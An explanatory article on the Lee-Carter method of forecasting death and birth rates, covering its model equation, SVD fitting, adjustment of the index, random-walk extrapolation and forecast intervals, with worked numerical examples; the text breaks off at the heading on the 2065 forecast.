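# The Lee-Carter method of forecasting death and birth rates, with its Lee-Miller, Booth-Maindonald-Smith and Hyndman-Ullah versions

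## Death rates, birth rates and what a forecast must supply

Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published the Lee-Carter method, a statistical procedure for forecasting death rates by age, in a 1992 study of the United States. The method condenses a table of death rates by age and calendar year into one number per year, extends that series into the future, and converts the result back into death rates for every age. Lee and Miller (2001), Booth, Maindonald and Smith (2002), and Hyndman and Ullah (2007) kept this design and changed its details. Forecasters have also applied the method to birth rates. Basellini, Camarda and Booth (2023), in *Thirty years on*, called the Lee-Carter method a breakthrough whose merit is that one index, almost always close to a straight line, captures how mortality changes.

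### Rates and exposure

Mortality forecasts start from the central death rate, m(x,t), which is the number of deaths at age x in year t divided by the exposure, the total person-years lived at that age in that year. One person alive for one year contributes one person-year. Someone who turns 70 on 1 July and lives to the end of the year contributes half a year at age 69 and half a year at age 70.

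*Methods Protocol for the Human Mortality Database* (Wilmoth, Andreev and colleagues, 2021), the manual of a database covering almost 40 countries and areas, gives an example with one year of age, one calendar year, a few people and one death. The exact time these people lived at that age during that year adds up to about 1.1 person-years, so the death rate is 1/1.1, or 0.91. Statistical offices seldom have exact dates for everyone. Here they would have only two head counts, two people on 1 January and one a year later, and would estimate the person-years as the average, 1.5, which gives a rate of 0.67. The two rates differ so much because the example has so few people; for large populations, estimates of this kind are generally quite reliable.

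A forecaster arranges the rates in a table with ages in rows and years in columns:

| Age | 1950 | 1951 | … | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | m(0,1950) | m(0,1951) | … | m(0,2000) |
| 1 | m(1,1950) | m(1,1951) | … | m(1,2000) |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 109 | m(109,1950) | m(109,1951) | … | m(109,2000) |
| 110 and over | m(110+,1950) | m(110+,1951) | … | m(110+,2000) |

Each column gives the death rates at every age in one year, and each row gives the rates at one age over time. People born in the same year move diagonally down the table, because those aged 20 in 1950 are 21 in 1951. With single years of age the table has 111 rows, so the 44 years of United States data from 1959 to 2002 contain 4,884 rates. Many forecasters use broader age groups. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* (2008), a working paper of the US Social Security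 Administration, uses 21: age 0, ages 1–4, five-year groups from 5–9 to 90–94, and everyone aged 95 or older.

Birth rates form a similar table with fewer rows. The age-specific fertility rate is the number of births to women of a given age in a given year, divided by the number of women of that age. Bozik and Bell (1987), in *Forecasting Age Specific Fertility Using Principal Components*, counted about 36 rows, for ages 14 to 49.

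### Why forecasters work with logarithms

Death rates differ enormously between ages. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, list how many of 100,000 newborns would still be alive at each age if the death rates of 2024 applied throughout their lives. Dividing the deaths between two ages by the person-years lived between them gives approximate death rates for that year. (The person-years here are five times the average of the numbers alive at the start and end of each age group.)

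| Age group | Alive at start of group | Deaths in group | Death rate | Log death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 99,282 | 80 | 0.00016 | −8.73 |
| 40–44 | 96,428 | 1,166 | 0.00243 | −6.02 |
| 60–64 | 88,595 | 4,462 | 0.01033 | −4.57 |
| 80–84 | 58,997 | 15,221 | 0.05924 | −2.83 |

If a forecast of these rates is 10 per cent too high in every row, its error on the log scale is also the same in every row, at ln(1.1) or about 0.095. But the forecast gives 1.6 too many deaths among 100,000 children aged 10–14 followed for a year, and 592 too many among 100,000 people aged 80–84.

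Taking logs also turns a death rate that falls by a fixed percentage each year into a straight line, which is easy to extend. Converting a log back into a rate always gives a positive number, as Booth and Tickle (2008) point out in *Mortality Modelling and Forecasting*. Bozik and Bell likewise took logs of their birth rates because the lower limits of their forecasts would otherwise have dropped below zero at ages where few women have children.

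A drawback of fitting a model to logs is that a 10 per cent error in death rates among children counts as much as a 10 per cent error among people in their eighties, although most deaths occur at old ages. The Lee-Carter method and two of its three later versions include a second fitting step that partly corrects for this.

### From one year's rates to life expectancy

A life table turns one column of death rates into life expectancy at birth, e(0). The formulas below come from Wilmoth and colleagues, and the numbers are from the row for American men aged 20 in 2024.

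1. Convert the death rate m into the probability q of dying before the next birthday: q = m / (1 + (1 − a)m). Here a is the average part of the year that people who die at that age live through, and the formulas set it to one half at every age except the first. A rate of 0.001029 gives a probability of 0.001028.
2. Start with 100,000 newborns and apply the probabilities one age after another. Of 100,000 boys, 98,783 reach age 20, and 102 of those die before 21.
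3. Count the years lived at each age. Survivors contribute a full year and the dead half a year, so the men live 98,783 − 51 = 98,732 years at age 20.
4. Add up the years lived from a given age onward and divide by the number of people who reach that age. From age 20 the men live 5,668,761 years in all, or 57.4 years each. The same sum from age 0, divided by 100,000, is life expectancy at birth.

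Most infant deaths occur early in the first year, so one half is a poor guess for a at that age. The formula that Wilmoth and colleagues use gives an average age at death of about 50 days for American boys who died in infancy in 2024. At the highest ages, so few people remain that the observed rates are erratic. The database replaces them with a smooth curve that starts between ages 80 and 95, depending on the number of deaths.

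Arias and colleagues put life expectancy at birth for men and women together at 79.0 years in 2024, up from 78.4 in 2023. This is the average age people would reach if they lived their whole lives under the death rates of 2024. If death rates keep falling, babies born in 2024 will live longer than that on average. Predicting how long a generation will live therefore requires forecasts of future death rates.

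Life expectancy also weights ages very differently from the log scale. Cutting the 2024 death rate at ages 10–14 by a tenth would prevent 8 of the 80 deaths in the table. Each child saved would have about 67 years left to live, so the cut would add roughly two days to e(0). The same proportional cut at ages 80–84 would prevent about 1,500 deaths and add about six weeks, even though each person saved would have only about eight years left. A forecast can therefore do well on log death rates and poorly on life expectancy, or the other way round.

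### Who uses the forecasts, and for what

Public pension systems need to know how many people will draw benefits and for how long. *Mortality Heterogeneity and Actuarial Fairness in China's Notional Defined Contribution Pension System* (2026), for example, fits the Lee-Carter model to China's death rates for 1994 to 2020 to study how fairly the country's pensions treat people with different life spans. Insurers sell annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives, and *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* (2025) uses mortality forecasts to price them. Statistical offices need death rates to project the population. They project births by multiplying forecast fertility rates by the projected number of women at each age.

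All of these users need more than a forecast of life expectancy. A pension fund depends on death rates above age 65, and two very different sets of rates can produce the same life expectancy at birth. A usable forecast gives a rate for every age in every future year, along with a measure of how large its errors could be.

For a long time most official agencies relied on expert judgement. Booth and Tickle found that the resulting forecasts were persistently too cautious, because experts were reluctant to believe that past declines in mortality would continue. Projections in the United States, Britain and Australia all underestimated the improvement. Booth and Tickle regard extrapolation, in which a statistical model continues past trends, as the most successful alternative.

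### How to test a forecast

The fitting period is the span of past years used to estimate the model, and its last year is the jump-off year. The forecast starts from the jump-off rates, which may be either the rates observed in that year or the model's fitted rates for it. Booth, Hyndman and colleagues (2006), in *Lee-Carter mortality forecasting*, treat the choice between the two as one of the main differences between versions of the method. The horizon is the number of years from the jump-off year to the year being forecast. Booth and Tickle pass on the advice that the data should cover more years than the horizon, preferably two or three times as many.

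A backtest is a better guide to how well a model will forecast than its fit to past data, which is a poor one. In a backtest, the forecaster uses only the data up to some past year, forecasts the years after it, and compares the results with what happened. The Social Security working paper did this for 16 countries. It fitted its models to data up to 1979 and forecast every later year, then added 1980 to the data and forecast again, continuing until only one year remained to forecast. For the United States this produced 23 forecasts one year ahead, 22 forecasts two years ahead, and so on down to a single forecast 23 years ahead, 276 in all. Using many jump-off years keeps a single unusual one from deciding the outcome.

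The error of a forecast is the forecast value minus the actual one. Suppose four forecasts of life expectancy have errors of −0.5, +0.3, −0.4 and +0.2 years. The mean error is −0.1 years, so the forecasts were slightly too low on average, but the positive and negative errors mostly cancelled out. The mean absolute error ignores the signs and gives the typical size of an error, here 0.35 years. A negative error in log death rates means the forecast death rates were too low, which normally goes with a positive error in life expectancy.

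A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability. Bell (1988), in *Applying Time Series Models in Forecasting Age-Specific Fertility Rates*, gives the usual method, which is to go one standard error either side of the forecast for an interval of about 67 per cent, or two for about 95 per cent. An interval that is symmetric on the log scale extends further above the central rate than below it when converted to rates. If the forecast log death rate at ages 80–84 is −2.83 with a standard error of 0.1, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.048 to 0.072 around a central rate of 0.059. Backtests can also check intervals, by counting how often the actual value fell inside.

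### Why not forecast each age separately?

The simplest way to extrapolate death rates is to continue the trend at each age separately. This works well over short horizons. In 1997 Bell modelled each age with its own random walk with drift (a series that changes every year by a constant amount plus an unpredictable shock), and his short-term forecasts were at least as accurate as those of more elaborate methods.

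Small differences in how fast death rates fall at neighbouring ages add up over long horizons and can make a forecast implausible. In 2024 the American death rate was about 0.0103 at ages 60–64 and 0.0149 at ages 65–69. If the first falls by 1 per cent a year and the second by 2 per cent, after 37 years the forecast death rate for people in their late sixties will be lower than for people in their early sixties, a pattern that no large population shows. A ten-year backtest would not reveal the problem.

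Separate forecasts for each age also misstate uncertainty. A bad influenza winter raises death rates at many ages at once. If a forecaster treats the shocks at different ages as unrelated, the shocks largely cancel out when the ages are combined, and the forecast interval for total deaths or life expectancy is too narrow.

One remedy is to find a few age patterns that, added together in varying amounts, reproduce every column of the table, and then to forecast only the amounts. Principal component analysis finds such patterns. Ledermann and Breas introduced it to the study of mortality in 1959. They needed five factors to summarise 154 life tables compiled by the United Nations, according to *Modeling Survivorship Function Through Principal Component Analysis* (Mitra and Levin, 1992). Bozik and Bell used it in 1987 to forecast American birth rates, reducing 33 ages to four components, and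 Bell and Monsell extended their approach to death rates in 1991. According to *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method* (Girosi and King, 2007), such methods became widely used only with Lee and Carter's simpler version, which keeps a single component.

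## Lee and Carter's model of United States death rates

Lee and Carter built their model on American death rates from 1933 to 1987, for men and women together. The data covered 19 age groups (under 1, 1–4, five-year groups from 5–9 to 80–84, and 85 or older) over 55 years, for a total of 1,045 rates. Their model replaces these with two numbers for each age group and one for each year, 93 in all.

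### The equation

The model splits the log death rate at age x in year t into three parts:

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t) + e(x,t)

- a(x), the average age pattern, is the mean log death rate at age x over the fitting period.
- k(t), the mortality index, is the single number for year t that stands for the general level of mortality. It falls when death rates fall.
- b(x), the age response, is the change in the log death rate at age x when the index changes by one unit.
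- e(x,t) is the error, whatever the other terms miss. It has no connection with e(0), life expectancy at birth. Carter and Prskawetz (2001), in *Examining Structural Shifts in Mortality Using the Lee-Carter Method*, attribute it to historical influences on particular ages.

Without the error term, and converted back from logs, the model is m(x,t) = exp(a(x)) × exp(b(x)k(t)). The factor exp(a(x)) is the average death rate at that age, and exp(b(x)k(t)) moves the rate above or below it. If the index k(t) falls from 0 to −5, the death rate at an age where b(x) is 0.1 is multiplied by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, a fall of 39 per cent. At an age where b(x) is 0.03, it falls by only 14 per cent. If b(x) is negative, the death rate at that age rises while mortality in general declines.

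The equation allows k(t) to follow any path. If k(t) falls by the same amount every year, the death rate at each age falls by a constant percentage a year, and that percentage differs from age to age.

The term b(x) is the same in every year, which restricts the model. If in the 1930s the log death rate of small children fell three times as fast as that of people in their seventies, the ratio must be the same in the 1980s. The model needs this restriction to describe each year with a single number.

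### Two constraints

Many different sets of a(x), b(x) and k(t) produce the same death rates. Doubling every b(x) and halving every k(t) leaves each product b(x)k(t) unchanged. Adding 1 to every k(t) and subtracting b(x) from a(x) also leaves the rates unchanged, because a(x) − b(x) + b(x)(k(t) + 1) equals a(x) + b(x)k(t). More data would not help to choose between these sets, since they all fit equally well.

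Lee and Carter required the b(x) to sum to 1 over the age groups and the k(t) to sum to 0 over the years. The first constraint rules out doubling every b(x) and halving every k(t), which would leave the fitted death rates unchanged. The second fixes the zero point of k(t). A unique solution requires exactly two constraints, according to *Fast Estimation of the Renshaw-Haberman Model and Its Variants* (2023). These two leave 91 of the model's 93 parameters free.

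The constraints also determine how to interpret the parameters. Steeghs (2020), in *Parameter Uncertainty In The Lee-Carter Model*, averages the equation over all years. The b(x)k(t) term drops out because k(t) averages zero, and the errors roughly cancel, which leaves a(x) equal to the average log death rate. Because the b(x) sum to 1, each one is that age group's share of the total change in log death rates when the index k(t) changes.

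The b(x) values sum to 1, so their average depends on the number of age groups. With 19 groups the average is 1/19, or about 0.053. With 111 single years of age it is about 0.009, so the index has to change roughly six times as much to describe the same decline. Index values from tables with different age groups are therefore not comparable.

Other authors use other constraints. Girosi and King make the squares of the b(x) sum to 1, and Richards and Currie (2009) put a similar condition on k(t). The choice of constraint changes the estimates of b(x) and k(t) but not the fitted death rates.

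### Fitting the model by singular value decomposition

Ordinary regression estimates how a quantity responds to something the statistician has already measured. Here nobody has measured k(t), so b(x) and k(t) both have to come out of the same table. Lee and Carter found them with singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple products of one column and one row. *Mortality Forecasting under Climate Risk* (2025) lists the steps:

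1. Average the log death rates at each age over all years. This gives a(x).
2. Subtract a(x) from every log death rate at age x. The result is the centred matrix, whose entries are positive where a rate was above its age's average and negative where it was below.
3. Decompose the centred matrix. Each term of the sum is a singular value s (a positive number) times a column u, with one entry per age, times a row v, with one entry per year. The squares of the entries of u add up to 1, and so do those of v. The terms come in order, largest s first.
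4. Keep the first term and treat all the others as error.
5. Rescale. Dividing u by the sum of its entries gives b(x). Multiplying v by s and by that same sum gives k(t).

Software may return u and v with every sign reversed, but dividing by the sum of u cancels the reversal. The index sums to zero without a separate step, because v is a weighted sum of the rows of the centred matrix, and each row sums to zero.

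### A worked example

Three age groups have these death rates over four years:

| Age group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.00270 | 0.00221 | 0.00181 | 0.00148 |
| Middle | 0.00599 | 0.00531 | 0.00471 | 0.00418 |
| Old | 0.05637 | 0.05204 | 0.04804 | 0.04435 |

The logs of the four rates for the young are −5.915, −6.115, −6.315 and −6.515, and their mean is −6.215. Converted back to a rate this is 0.002, the geometric mean of the row. The same calculation gives a(x) = −5.298 for the middle group, a rate of 0.005, and −2.996 for the old, a rate of 0.05. Subtracting a(x) from the logs produces the centred matrix:

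| Age group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Middle | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Old | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

The rows for the middle and old groups are 0.6 and 0.4 times the row for the young group. When all rows are multiples of one another, a single term reproduces the whole matrix and can be found with a pocket calculator.

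The singular value is the square root of the sum of all twelve squared entries. The squares add up to 0.200 for the young, 0.072 for the middle group and 0.032 for the old, for a total of 0.304, so s = √0.304 = 0.551.

Dividing any column by its length gives u. The column for year 1 is (0.30, 0.18, 0.12) and its length is √0.1368 = 0.370, so u = (0.811, 0.487, 0.324). Similarly, dividing any row by its length gives v. The row for the young has length √0.200 = 0.447, so v = (0.671, 0.224, −0.224, −0.671).

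The entries of u sum to 1.622, and dividing u by this sum gives b = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Multiplying v by 0.551 × 1.622 = 0.894 gives k = (0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6). As a check, the fitted log death rate of the young in year 1 is −6.215 + 0.5 × 0.6 = −5.915, which is the log of 0.0027.

### Why the first term is the best fit

Real tables never fit this neatly. Suppose that the log death rates of the young were 0.02 higher in years 1 and 4 and 0.02 lower in years 2 and 3, and that the other two groups deviated by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The row averages do not change, and the centred matrix becomes:

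| Age group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Middle | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Old | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

The SVD now has two terms, with singular values of 0.551 and 0.069. The first term is the same as before, so b(x) and k(t) are too. The second contains the deviations of 0.02, which the model treats as error. The squared entries of the matrix sum to 0.3088, and the first term accounts for 0.3040 of that, or 98.4 per cent. Authors call this ratio the share of variance that the model explains.

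No other choice of b(x) and k(t) leaves a smaller sum of squared errors. If any age pattern is scaled to length 1 and given the best multiplier for each year, it reduces the sum of squares by a weighted average of the squared singular values, which here are 0.3040, 0.0048 and 0. The weights depend on how closely the pattern resembles each column u. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so the greatest possible reduction is 0.3040, and only the first column u achieves it. Assuming that all three ages respond equally would give a reduction of 0.2672, which is 86.5 per cent of the total sum of squares.

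Girosi and King add that the least-squares solution is also the maximum likelihood solution (the one under which the observed data are most probable) if the errors are normally distributed with the same variance at every age. That condition is doubtful for death rates, because a rate based on 50 deaths is much noisier than one based on 50,000.

### The fit to American rates, 1933–1987

Lee and Carter's published values for seven of their age groups show the shapes of a(x) and b(x). The average death rate is exp(a(x)).

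| Age group | a(x) | Average death rate | b(x) | Fall in the rate if the index drops by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.64 | 0.0262 | 0.091 | 60% |
| 1–4 | −6.71 | 0.0012 | 0.110 | 67% |
| 10–14 | −7.56 | 0.0005 | 0.084 | 57% |
| 15–19 | −6.76 | 0.0012 | 0.047 | 38% |
| 30–34 | −6.23 | 0.0020 | 0.062 | 46% |
| 60–64 | −3.86 | 0.0212 | 0.029 | 26% |
| 80–84 | −2.20 | 0.1103 | 0.031 | 27% |

The average age pattern starts high in infancy, falls to its lowest point at ages 10–14, and then rises into old age. The age response is largest in early childhood and falls to about 0.03 at every age from 60 to 84. It dips at ages 15–19, where death rates declined much less than at the ages just below.

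*The Lee-Carter Model* (2017), a set of university course notes, repeats the calculation with rates from the Human Mortality Database and comes very close to the original results. The index falls steadily from 1933 to 1987, and the fitted curves for those two years follow the observed rates well. For the group aged 85 and over, the notes calculate the death rate by dividing the number of life-table survivors to age 85 by the total years they live after that age.

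According to Steeghs, the model accounted for nearly all of the variation over time in the American rates. Booth, Maindonald and Smith (2002) report in *Age-Time Interactions in Mortality Projection* that the share is typically about 95 per cent in countries with low mortality. Girosi and King put it at 93 per cent for American men from 1950 to 2000.

A high share of explained variation is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. Death rates fell so far over these decades that most of the variation is the decline itself, so any method that captures a steady decline will explain a high share. The remaining errors can still matter to a forecaster, especially if they fall in the last year of the data or at ages where many people die.

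Lee and Carter found an open age group starting at 85 too coarse, because under the death rates of 1987, 30 per cent of Americans and 39 per cent of American women would live to 85. They therefore extended the schedules in five-year groups to 105–109. For a(x) they relied on research by Coale and Guo and by Coale and Kisker, who found that after age 80 the log death rate rises by less and less with each year of age. Under Gompertz's law of 1825, the traditional formula, it would rise by the same amount each year. In the extended schedule, a(x) rises by 0.41 between ages 80–84 and 85–89 but by only 0.34 between 100–104 and 105–109. They kept b(x) constant above 85 because they had no pattern to follow.

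Lee and Carter seem to have closed each year's life table by applying the same idea to that year's rates, with a death rate of about 0.72 at ages 105–109. *The Lee-Carter Model* reports that actual rates at those ages are lower, and that using the published a(x) and b(x) at all ages gives simpler and better forecasts.

### Matching each year's deaths

Because the SVD works on log death rates, a model that fits children very well and the old slightly badly can miss the number of deaths in a year by a wide margin. Lee and Carter corrected this with a second fitting step, the adjustment of the index. They kept a(x) and b(x) and looked for the value of k(t) that solves

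D(t) = Σ N(x,t) exp(a(x) + b(x)k(t))

where D(t) is the total number of deaths in year t, N(x,t) is the population at age x, and the sum runs over all ages.

Take year 1 of the second version of the example and suppose that there are 100,000 people in each of the three groups. The observed deaths and the deaths under the two values of the index are:

| Age group | Observed deaths | SVD fit, k = 0.600 | Adjusted fit, k = 0.517 |
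|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 275 | 270 | 259 |
| Middle | 587 | 599 | 584 |
| Old | 5,526 | 5,637 | 5,545 |
| Total | 6,388 | 6,506 | 6,388 |

With the index k at 0.600, the model gives 118 deaths too many. There is no formula for the right value, so a computer searches for it. At k = 0.600, the fitted total changes by about 1,442 deaths per unit of k, so the computer lowers k by 118/1,442, or 0.082, to 0.518. The total is then only one death too high, and repeating the calculation once gives 0.517.

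The old account for 87 per cent of the deaths in this example, so they largely determine the adjusted index. Their fitted deaths are now within 0.4 per cent of the observed number, while the fitted deaths of the young are 6 per cent too low. The adjustment gives more weight to the ages at which most people die. After the adjustment, the index may no longer average exactly zero over the fitting period.

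Girosi and King found that the equation for k(t) can have two solutions or none. If every b(x) is positive, total deaths rise with k(t), so exactly one value gives the observed total. If some b(x) are negative, raising k(t) adds deaths at some ages and removes them at others. The total then falls at first and rises later, so two values of k(t) may give the observed total, or none may. This seldom happens with deaths from all causes, which have declined at nearly all ages in most countries. It is common when the data cover a single cause of death, and Girosi and King advise against adjusting k(t) in that case.

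### Carrying the index back to 1900

Lee and Carter used the same equation to estimate the index for years outside the table, because it requires the total number of deaths and the population by age but not death rates by age. This extended the index from 1933–1987 to 1900–1989.

In the example, suppose that 7,000 people died in some earlier year, again with 100,000 people in each group. Solving the equation gives k = 0.93, and the model then gives a death rate for each age, such as 0.0032 for the young. These rates are calculated from the total number of deaths and the b(x) estimated on later data, not observed. The accuracy of the early part of the American index therefore depends on the assumption that death rates at each age responded to k before 1933 as they did in 1933–1987. If child mortality responded differently before 1933, the estimated index for those years would be wrong even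 though the total number of deaths matched exactly.

### Is the adjusted fit still a least-squares fit?

The adjusted index fits the log death rates less closely than the SVD's index. In year 1 of the example, the squared errors sum to 0.0038 with the adjusted index and 0.0012 with the SVD's. In the same 2002 study, Booth and colleagues objected that the adjustment leaves it unclear what the method as a whole minimises. Ages with many deaths get more weight, but nobody chose the weights, and they do not correspond to any standard statistical criterion. This makes it hard to compare the fit over different periods. Booth and colleagues replaced the adjustment with one that fits the deaths at each age, and Lee and Miller matched life expectancy at birth instead of total deaths.

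In a 1993 technical report, Wilmoth proposed dealing with the problem in the first fitting step. One of his two methods weights each squared error by the number of deaths at that age in that year. This also helps with small countries, where there may be no deaths at some age in a given year. The log death rate is then undefined, and the SVD can't be computed from a table with a missing value. The weighted method gives that value a weight of zero, so the fit ignores it.

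Girosi and King reject the weighting because deaths are subject to chance, and valid weights have to come from outside the data the model is meant to explain. The SVD also doesn't work with unequal weights, and a numerical search may stop at a solution that is not the best one. They prefer Wilmoth's other method, maximum likelihood, which treats the deaths at each age as a random count with a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of independent events). Its average is the population times the model's death rate, so ages with many deaths automatically have more influence on the fit, and a count of zero causes no trouble.

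In practice the fitting methods give similar estimates. Koissi and colleagues compared the SVD, weighted least squares and maximum likelihood on Scandinavian data in 2006, and according to Steeghs the values of a(x) and b(x) were almost identical. Carter and Prskawetz also call the differences marginal. Girosi and King leave out the adjustment because they do not regard it as a defining feature of the method. The course notes leave it out too and still obtain essentially the original path of the index.

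This agreement concerns the age patterns and the general course of the index. In a single year the adjustment can change the index noticeably, as in the example, where it lowered the index from 0.600 to 0.517. Such a change matters most in the last year of the data, because the forecast of k(t) starts there.

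## Extrapolating the index: Lee and Carter's forecast to 2065

Lee and Carter had a value of the index k(t) for every year from 1900 to 1989. They kept a(x) and b(x) at their estimated values and forecast only k(t), extending it to 2065.

### A random walk with drift

Lee and Carter tried several ARIMA models, the standard family of statistical models for a series recorded at regular intervals. For the American index they settled on one of the simplest, the random walk with drift:

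k(t) = k(t−1) + d + shock(t)

The drift d is the change expected each year, and it is negative when mortality declines. The shock is the unpredictable part of the change. It averages zero, has the same standard deviation every year and does not depend on earlier shocks.

In a random walk, a shock has a permanent effect. If a bad winter leaves the index 1 unit higher than expected, the forecast for every later year is higher too. If the index instead followed a straight line with independent deviations around it, it would return to the line the year after a bad winter. Its forecast interval for 2065 would then be little wider than the one for 1990, whereas the intervals of a random walk keep widening. Girosi and King point out that Lee and Carter expected other ARIMA models to suit other data sets, but that forecasters have used the random walk with drift almost exclusively.

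### Estimating the drift

With four years of data there are three yearly changes:

k(2) − k(1) = d + shock(2)
k(3) − k(2) = d + shock(3)
k(4) − k(3) = d + shock(4)

Adding the three lines cancels k(2) and k(3) and leaves k(4) − k(1) = 3d plus the sum of the shocks. The shocks average zero, so the best guess is that their sum is zero as well. For T years of data this gives

d = (k(T) − k(1)) / (T − 1)

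In the three-age example the index was 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. The drift is therefore (−0.6 − 0.6)/3 = −0.4, and the forecast for year 5 is −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0. The model turns this into death rates:

| Age group | Average rate | b(x) | Rate in year 4 | Forecast for year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.00148 | 0.002 × exp(−0.5) = 0.00121 |
| Middle | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.00418 | 0.005 × exp(−0.3) = 0.00370 |
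| Old | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0443 | 0.05 × exp(−0.2) = 0.0409 |

The values between the first year and the last have no effect on the drift. If the index had been 0.6, 0.9, −1.3 and −0.6, the drift would still be −0.4 and the forecast still −1.0. But the estimated size of the shocks, which is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, would rise from zero to about 1.6, so the forecast would have a wide interval.

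The American forecast thus depends heavily on the index in two years, 1900 and 1989. If the index for 1900 were 1 unit higher, the drift would be steeper by 1/89 of a unit a year, and the forecast for 2065 would be lower by 76/89, or 0.85 units. The 1900 value is one of those that Lee and Carter calculated without death rates by age. An error of 1 unit in the 1989 index would shift the forecast for 2065 by 1.85 units, because it changes both the starting point and the drift.

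Lee and Carter's forecasts hardly changed when they shortened the base period from 90 years to 30, because the index had fallen so steadily that lines drawn from different starting years had nearly the same slope. Base periods of 10 or 20 years gave less stable results.

The forecast death rates, like the fitted ones, do not depend on the constraints that Lee and Carter put on b(x) and k(t). According to a theorem in *Identification and Forecasting in Mortality Models*, a method of extrapolation has this property if and only if rescaling or shifting the index rescales or shifts the forecast in the same way. The random walk with drift meets this condition, but forecasting the index by its percentage growth would not, because the percentages depend on where the index's zero point lies.

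### How uncertainty grows

For the United States, Lee and Carter estimated a drift of −0.365 a year and a shock standard deviation of 0.652. The drift implies that the death rate at each age falls by a steady proportion each year, roughly 0.365 times b(x). This is about 3.9 per cent at ages 1–4, 1.7 per cent at ages 15–19, and 1.1 per cent at ages 80–84.

The index h years ahead is its last value, plus h times the drift, plus the sum of h shocks. The shocks are independent, so their variances add up, and the standard deviation of the sum is 0.652 × √h. After 25 years the expected change is 25 × −0.365 = −9.1, and the standard deviation from the shocks alone is 0.652 × 5 = 3.3.

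The drift is itself an estimate, and its standard error is the shock standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of yearly changes. With 89 changes that is 0.652/√89 = 0.069. The same error enters the forecast every year, so after h years it has grown to 0.069 × h. The total variance is

0.652² × (h + h²/89)

| Years ahead | Year | Expected change in k | SD from shocks | SD from drift | Combined SD |
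|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1990 | −0.4 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 2014 | −9.1 | 3.26 | 1.73 | 3.69 |
| 61 | 2050 | −22.3 | 5.09 | 4.22 | 6.61 |
| 76 | 2065 | −27.7 | 5.68 | 5.25 | 7.74 |

Uncertainty in the drift hardly matters one year ahead, but by 2065 it is almost as large as the uncertainty from the accumulated shocks, and leaving it out would make the interval about a quarter too narrow. The formula also shows why short base periods are risky. With only ten years of data, the standard error of the drift would be 0.217, and this alone would contribute a standard deviation of 16.5 to the index for 2065.

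A computer can produce the same intervals by simulation. *The Lee-Carter Model* contains an example with fifty random paths over fifty years, starting from an index of −11.05 in 1989. Each year, the index changes by the drift plus a random shock. The forecaster can calculate a life table for each path and use the results to find intervals for life expectancy or the cost of a pension, without a separate formula for each.

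Because every age shares the same index, shocks do not falsely cancel out between ages the way they do when each age is forecast separately. The width of the interval for an individual rate depends on b(x). In 2065 the upper 95 per cent limit is about 1.6 times the central forecast of the death rate at ages 80–84, but more than five times at ages 1–4.

### The 1918 influenza

The index jumped in 1918, when influenza killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, and fell back the next year. Lee and Carter gave their time series model a dummy variable that equals 1 in 1918 and 0 in every other year. Its coefficient absorbs the extra mortality, so the epidemic does not count as an ordinary shock.

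The dummy affects the forecast intervals much more than the central forecast. If an epidemic raises the index by 5 units for a single year, one yearly change is 5 units too high and the next is 5 units too low. These errors cancel in the drift, but their squares add about 50 to a sum of squared shocks that would otherwise be about 37. Without the dummy, the shock standard deviation would rise from 0.65 to about 1.0, making every forecast interval about 50% wider.

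Li and Chan (2005), in *The Lee-Carter Model for Forecasting Mortality Revisited*, objected that Lee and Carter had picked out 1918 from prior knowledge rather than by a statistical test. They searched for disturbances in the American index for 1900–2000 and the Canadian index for 1921–2000. For each year they estimated the effects of four kinds of disturbance: a one-year jump, a permanent shift, a jump that fades away, and a shock that spreads through the series as ordinary shocks do. If the largest effect was more than 2.5 times its standard error, they flagged the year, removed the effect, re-estimated the model and searched again, until they found no more. The adjusted models fitted better and gave more precise forecasts.

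Their analysis also explains why the date of a disturbance matters. A random walk treats every shock as permanent, which is wrong for an epidemic that lasts a year. An epidemic in the middle of the data does not affect the central forecast, because the drift formula uses only the first and last years. But if the epidemic comes in the last year, the forecast starts from that year's distorted index. Suppose year 4 of the three-age example had been a bad influenza year with an index of −0.4 instead of −0.6. The drift would be −0.33, the forecast for year 5 would be −0.73 instead of −1.0, and the error would grow with every further year.

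An interval built on a series without exceptional years, however, gives the range of outcomes if no such event happens again. Li and Chan define outliers as events that do not repeat, which is a strong assumption about epidemics over 76 years.

### Why not extrapolate life expectancy directly?

Life expectancy at birth is also a single number for each year, and it could be forecast without a model of death rates. Lee and Carter preferred the index because it had fallen at a roughly constant pace, with roughly constant variability, since 1900, as a random walk with drift assumes. Life expectancy had risen more and more slowly, and its fluctuations had become smaller.

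American life expectancy was 47.3 years in 1900, 68.2 in 1950 and 75.1 in 1989. It rose by an average of 0.42 years annually in the first half of the century and 0.18 afterwards. A random walk with drift fitted to these figures would continue to rise at the whole period's average rate, 0.31 years annually, and reach almost 99 years in 2065.

Life expectancy can rise more slowly even when death rates fall as fast as before, because the same percentage decline adds fewer years as deaths shift from childhood to old age. The forecasts in *The Lee-Carter Model* show this effect continuing. A fall in the index from −23.3 to −33.3 raises life expectancy from 80.7 to 84.3, a gain of 3.6 years, and a further fall of 10 units adds 3.4 years.

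### The forecast for 2065

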